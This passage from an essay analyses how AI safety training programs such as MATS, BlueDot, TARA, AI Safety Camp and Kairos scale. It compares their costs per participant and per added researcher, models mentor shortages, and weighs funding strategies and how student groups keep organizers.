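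Groups unwilling to hold a lottery could instead follow up the people who sign up too late. Athey and Palikot had data on 160 women who registered for the Polish online course after it had closed. Their employment followed almost the same path as that of the women who had lost the lottery, reaching about 20% after 13 months. But the course had filled within hours, so missing it was largely luck. In a study group that takes three weeks to fill, the last people to sign up may be less interested, which would make them a worse comparison group.

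## What it takes to train many people

If nine study groups pooled the results of their lotteries and found that meetings help, the finding would apply to a few hundred people, in groups whose leaders cared enough to join an experiment. Funders would then want the same benefit for thousands. Whether they could get it depends on which parts of the training they can expand cheaply.

### Groups are easier to copy than mentors

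A reading list takes the same work to prepare for ten readers as for ten thousand, but administration used to be harder to scale. For BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course, two people spent two weeks on applications and one person spent three months on logistics. Software now does most of this work, including scoring applicants and moving people between groups, and running a course takes about a fifth of a full-time job.

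A shortage of discussion leaders held BlueDot back more. In 2022 staff sent last-minute messages to people they knew to find leaders. BlueDot now hires Teaching Fellows, tests them in a mock discussion, and has each one lead five to ten courses while working half time or full time. If each course means one group of about eight, each fellow leads 40 to 80 people.

Each research mentor can take on far fewer people. MATS grew from 30 participants with 5 mentors to 60 with 15, so the number per mentor fell from six to four. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports about 120 participants and 100 mentors in a 2026 cohort, or 1.2 participants per mentor. Some mentors may share participants, in which case the average mentor works with more people than that ratio suggests. Still, MATS has clearly grown by adding mentors rather than by giving each one more participants.

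This is a problem because regular contact with more experienced researchers was the design feature with the best evidence. AI tutors may take over some of the explaining, but they can't give references that alignment employers trust.

Mentored places are also getting more expensive. MATS gave each participant in summer 2026 a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing. For winter 2027, it offers $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month of computing on technical projects. Over three months that could come to $67,200, about two and a half times the summer 2026 total, before housing, meals and travel. Kairos, a non-profit that runs several AI safety training programs, used to keep computing costs low in SPAR, its mostly online program that pairs beginners with research mentors. It now thinks it should spend more on computing and hire more staff.

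### What a place costs

Programs calculate their costs differently, so the table states the basis for each figure. The range for AI Safety Camp comes from Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which assumes 100 participants a year.

| Program | Cost per participant | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | £440 (about $540) | BlueDot's own estimate |
| TARA, 2025 | A$899 (about $570) | A$18,880 for 21 people; unpaid organizers, free rooms |
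| ML4Good bootcamp | About €1,500 | €30,000 for about 20 people |
| AI Safety Camp | $600–3,000 | $60,000–300,000 a year for 100 people |
| MATS, summer 2025 | $35,000 | What MATS asked donors for per extra place |

TARA's organizers also give the cost of adding one more person, A$382. It is lower than the average because the teaching assistant costs the same for 21 people as for 30. With 30 participants, the total would be about A$22,300, or A$744 each. At some point the program would need a second assistant, which would sharply raise the average cost. The A$382 figure is useful for deciding whether to fill an empty seat but would be badly misleading for deciding whether to open in another city, especially as the organizers expect to pay for work that volunteers did the first time.

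The cost of a MATS place has risen. An extra participant cost $22,400 in winter 2023–24, and MATS quoted $24,400 for the following summer. Kidd then asked donors for $35,000 per person for summer 2025. MATS had given the same $35,000 figure for an earlier cohort, but that figure excluded staff time.

No budget includes the time that applicants spend. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application that ended without an offer, including four on the general form and thirteen on questions from particular mentors. For summer 2026, MATS had 2,203 applicants, of whom 804 reached the final stage, where people apply to mentors. If everyone spent four hours and the finalists spent thirteen more, the total was about 19,000 hours, or about 150 for each of the 126 offers. MATS had changed its process since yeedrag applied,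 so the true figure could be quite different.

### From participants to added researchers

A cheap place isn't necessarily a cheap way to get a researcher. The two costs are related by

cost per added researcher = cost per participant / share of participants whom the program adds to the field

For AI Safety Camp, Arb Research divided a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 by 5 to 10 added researchers per hundred participants. This gives $6,000 to $60,000 per added researcher, and Arb Research quotes the middle, $12,000 to $30,000. The true number of added researchers could easily be 3 or 12 per hundred, so a fairer range would be $5,000 to $100,000.

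By the same calculation, BlueDot's 2022 course cost about £150,000 in total, if the £440 applies to all 342 people who got an offer. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 who later entered the field. But 85 of them already wanted an AI safety career. Dividing the total by only the other 20 gives about £7,500 each, which ignores any effect the course had on the 85.

MATS would need a very large effect to look cheap by this measure. If it adds 20 people to the field for every hundred it trains, each one costs $175,000, and if it adds 50, each costs $70,000. However, the people MATS adds are probably much closer to being able to work alone. Arb Research points out that programs at different career stages complement each other. One former camper, commenting on the assessment, described spending four months on the camp and an introductory course, attending two MATS programs, and then living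 on grants for independent research. The camp may have started that career, but it probably accounted for only a small part of the total cost.

Self-organized cohorts need little money, but they take up a lot of their members' time. *ARENA in 12 weeks* sets out a timetable that takes each member roughly 60 hours. If one member in a hundred becomes a researcher because of the cohort, the groups have used 6,000 hours of people's evenings, or three working years, per additional researcher. Not all of that time is necessarily wasted, since the other 99 may have enjoyed themselves or learned something useful for their jobs.

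### The Center for AI Safety's cost model

The most ambitious attempt to compare such programs is the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), which measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as making models robust to hostile inputs. Work by more able researchers or on more relevant topics counts for more, and later work counts for less.

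The simplest example in the analysis has ten undergraduates and a budget of $200,000. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years on a relevant topic. Without the program, they would work on something irrelevant. The benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars. The full model adds different weights for different jobs, for ability and relevance, and for the chance of leaving the field. Its results were:

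| Use of the money | Cost | Research years added | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Machine Learning Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| A well-funded student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
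| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

To its credit, the Center reported that its own course, the Scholars, which it had already discontinued, came out near the bottom. But the numbers depend mostly on weights that staff chose. One scientist working for a year counts as 84 research years because the model assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant. A professor counts as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of one, so ten people like Tom, the quick programmer, would equal one scientist. The Center calls most of its assumptions first-pass guesses and reports that the final impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics matter.

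A discussion of AI Safety Camp shows how much such results depend on their assumptions. A first estimate, in the same unit, was 333 research years per million dollars. Discounting future work by 20% a year, as the Center does, and counting only half of the new researchers as scientists reduced it to 75. Allowing for a three-year delay before they start would halve that figure.

The model's ranking of programs is more reliable than the amounts it estimates, and two of its findings probably hold. Stipends for people who already have a research opportunity look better than broad courses, and a group that includes doctoral students does well because they can start research soon. But the model omits competition between participants, which is important when training many people. It gives each participant a fixed chance of getting into a good PhD program or a research job, even though participants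 compete for the same places when several programs expand at once.

### More fellows than posts

The research fellowships are all expanding. Weronika Żurek, who wrote a 2026 review of talent constraints, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in AI safety this year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the entire field at about 1,100 full-time workers a year earlier. MATS has gone from two programs a year to three, with 120 people in each, for a total of 360 places. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before, and Kairos expects to accept well over 500 of them.

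Some of these fellows are students who will return to their degrees, and others will be counted twice because they attend two fellowships. Even so, the field would have to grow extremely fast to employ most of them. Kairos identified around 80 people who had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after its programs. It trained more than 600 people in its first year alone, so those 80 are at most about 13% of its participants. The count is deliberately conservative, and recent participants have had little time to find work.

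Nobody seems to have published good data on open posts. Thomas-Walters suggests collecting how long vacancies stay open and how many applicants there are per hire, and asking managers why searches fail. Kairos and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, report that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while posts for program managers and other generalists attract hundreds of applications but often only zero to five people who meet the core requirements. They were announcing a training program for generalists at the time, so they had a reason to stress the contrast, though Żurek reached a similar view from other sources.

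There aren't enough mentors for the number of fellows either. If each mentor takes three or four people, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows need between 500 and 830 mentors, unless some mentor in several rounds a year. The whole field had about 600 full-time technical workers in 2025. Many of the new mentors must therefore be fairly junior or come from outside the field. Kairos is hiring research managers partly to support newer and less experienced mentors.

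Kairos's latest grant illustrates how far funding could exceed the available supervision. Coefficient Giving gave it $50 million for two years. Half of that would fund about 700 places like those at MATS in a year, at $35,000 each, which is nearly twice as many as MATS offers. At 1.2 participants per mentor, those places would need almost 600 mentors.

### An illustrative model

A small model helps to show when a shortage of mentors matters and when it doesn't. Every number in it is an assumption. 1,000 people start in open study cohorts, and 50% finish. Of those who finish, 30% look for a place in a mentored research program, and half of those are good enough for a mentor to accept. That leaves 75 candidates. Fifteen mentors are available, and each takes three people, or four at a stretch. Then

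people trained = the smaller of (starters × share who finish × share who seek a place × share a mentor would accept) and (mentors × places per mentor)

Research training reaches 45 people if each mentor takes three, or 60 if each takes four. If two thirds of them become able to do independent research, the 1,000 people who started produce 30 or 40 researchers. Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

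| Change | Candidates | Trained, 3 per mentor | Trained, 4 per mentor | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 45 | 60 | Mentors |
| 2,000 people start | 150 | 45 | 60 | Mentors |
| 90% finish, as in TARA | 135 | 45 | 60 | Mentors |
| 15% finish, like MOOC learners who meant to | 22 | 22 | 22 | Candidates |
| 10% of finishers seek a place | 25 | 25 | 25 | Candidates |
| Mentors would accept one in five | 30 | 30 | 30 | Candidates |
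| 30 mentors | 75 | 75 | 75 | Candidates |

If the mentors took only 1.2 people each, as at MATS, they would train 18 people regardless of what happened in the study groups.

Under the starting assumptions, organizers could double recruitment or nearly double the completion rate without producing one more trained researcher. The extra candidates would still help, because mentors could be more selective. If a mentor's rating of an applicant correlates 0.5 with how well the applicant later does, choosing 45 people from 150 candidates instead of 75 would raise the average quality of the group by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is a modest gain if another thousand people have to spend their evenings studying to produce it.

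Some programs seem to be short of places, and others short of qualified applicants. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants as people they wanted, but MATS had room to make offers to only 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Among the ranked applicants, 36 of the 75 who had chosen theory as one of their tracks got an offer, compared with 107 of the 147 who had chosen experimental work as one of theirs. Żurek reports that quite a few fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. A fellowship can reject 97% of its applicants and still have empty places if too few of them meet its standard.

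Such a fellowship would benefit most from raising the share of candidates whom a mentor would accept. Study cohorts are supposed to raise that share, but the evidence that coursework carries over to research is too weak to show that they do.

A shortage of jobs can limit how many trained people the field employs. If employers have only 25 junior positions, the field gains at most 25 employees, whether it trains 45 people or 75. Adding mentors to a training program can worsen the shortage, because the same senior researchers would have to supervise the new hires.

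### Four ways to spend the next million dollars

One approach is to admit most applicants. Open cohorts are cheap, and early ratings of beginners are so noisy that a program which admits very few must turn away some of the best. A commenter on the Arb Research assessment says AI Safety Camp accepted about 80% of its applicants in 2018, and thinks some program should admit roughly that share of seriously interested people. The commenter adds that rejection also does harm, mostly to people who are unsure of themselves. Kairos took this approach for most of its history, with three staff and programs that cost little per extra participant. The model above is the main argument against relying on this approach alone.

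MATS takes the opposite approach, with fewer people and much closer supervision. Mentors get participants they want to work with, and good mentors' time is hard to replace. Growth may put this at risk. One critic argued that the typical MATS participant had got worse over several cohorts and that by the end of a program half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS disputes the claim about half of participants and cites better coding scores, mentor ratings and job placements. Both could be partly right, since a program can select increasingly skilled programmers who have thought less about the problem than earlier participants had. Neither has published data that would settle the dispute.

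A program could also train mentors first. The MATS interviews with employers led to a similar recommendation, to develop researchers who can eventually mentor others. But new mentors take years to train. Suppose the 15 mentors in the model each take three participants a year, and one participant in fifteen is ready to mentor three years later. There would still be 15 mentors in year three, 18 in year four and about 32 in year eight. If new mentors were ready after one year, the number would double by year five. People who expect very advanced AI within a few years will find the slower schedule close to useless.

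Programs could get mentors more quickly by being less strict about whom they accept. MATS received 78 mentor applications for winter 2024–25, and it accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, down from all of them in summer 2022. So plenty of people are willing to mentor, and the shortage is of those who meet a high standard. The evidence on whether to use the others is mixed. MATS alumni got less from inexperienced mentors, but the biology students whose skills improved had often been talking to postdocs, who were only a few years ahead of them. Pairing a less experienced mentor with a good research manager, as Kairos plans to do, seems worth testing with some of the people on MATS's waiting list.

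The last plan is to give money to individuals. Arb Research used records from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, to estimate that a year of full-time study costs $53,000 per person and a year of research by someone already in the field costs $80,000. A grant needs no organizer and suits someone like Lena, who can already choose and test a question. For a beginner, it is a poor substitute for a supervisor, and $53,000 would pay for about 90 places in a program like TARA. The stipends that did so well in the Center for AI Safety's model went to undergraduates who already had a research opportunity, so they also needed supervisors.

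Arb Research also points out that whether to fund new or existing researchers depends on who pays the new ones later. If a new researcher gets a job at a university or company, the original funder gets years of research for free. If the researcher returns to the same funder for a salary, that salary uses money that would have supported someone else.

### Who keeps a group running

A self-organized cohort at a university needs someone willing to book rooms and chase members every year, and organizers have to be replaced when they graduate. Plans to admit many people usually leave out this work. Of the volunteers Cornell accepted to lead study groups for its online course, two in five didn't see their group through to the end, even though the commitment lasted only one course.

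A former leader of Oxford's AI safety student group has described taking the job, while already busy and stressed, because it seemed that nobody else would. The group had set out to attract technical students who liked research, so when it needed new organizers, its members thought organizing was dull and lower in status. They did excellent work on projects they loved, but the leader was left to put up posters and keep attendance lists. The handover to the next leader went well, which the former leader puts down to luck.

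When a group turns its most enthusiastic members into researchers, it loses the people most likely to run it. Żurek thinks most organizers of university groups still want to be researchers themselves.

Outside support helps with some of this. Pathfinder, Kairos's program for student groups, has grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. About a year after its founding, Kairos was supporting nearly 100 groups and had given out more than $1.4 million in grants, or about $14,000 per group if split evenly. It now wants to pay regional organizers to look after several groups each, which would make the groups more stable but less self-organized.

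A group can reduce the risk from turnover without spending money by having two leaders. If a single leader has a 70% chance each year of either staying or finding a capable successor, the group has a 24% chance of surviving four years (0.7⁴). With two leaders whose chances are independent, its chance of surviving is 91% each year and 69% over four years. The chances of two friends who graduate in the same summer aren't independent, so the second leader should come from a different year.
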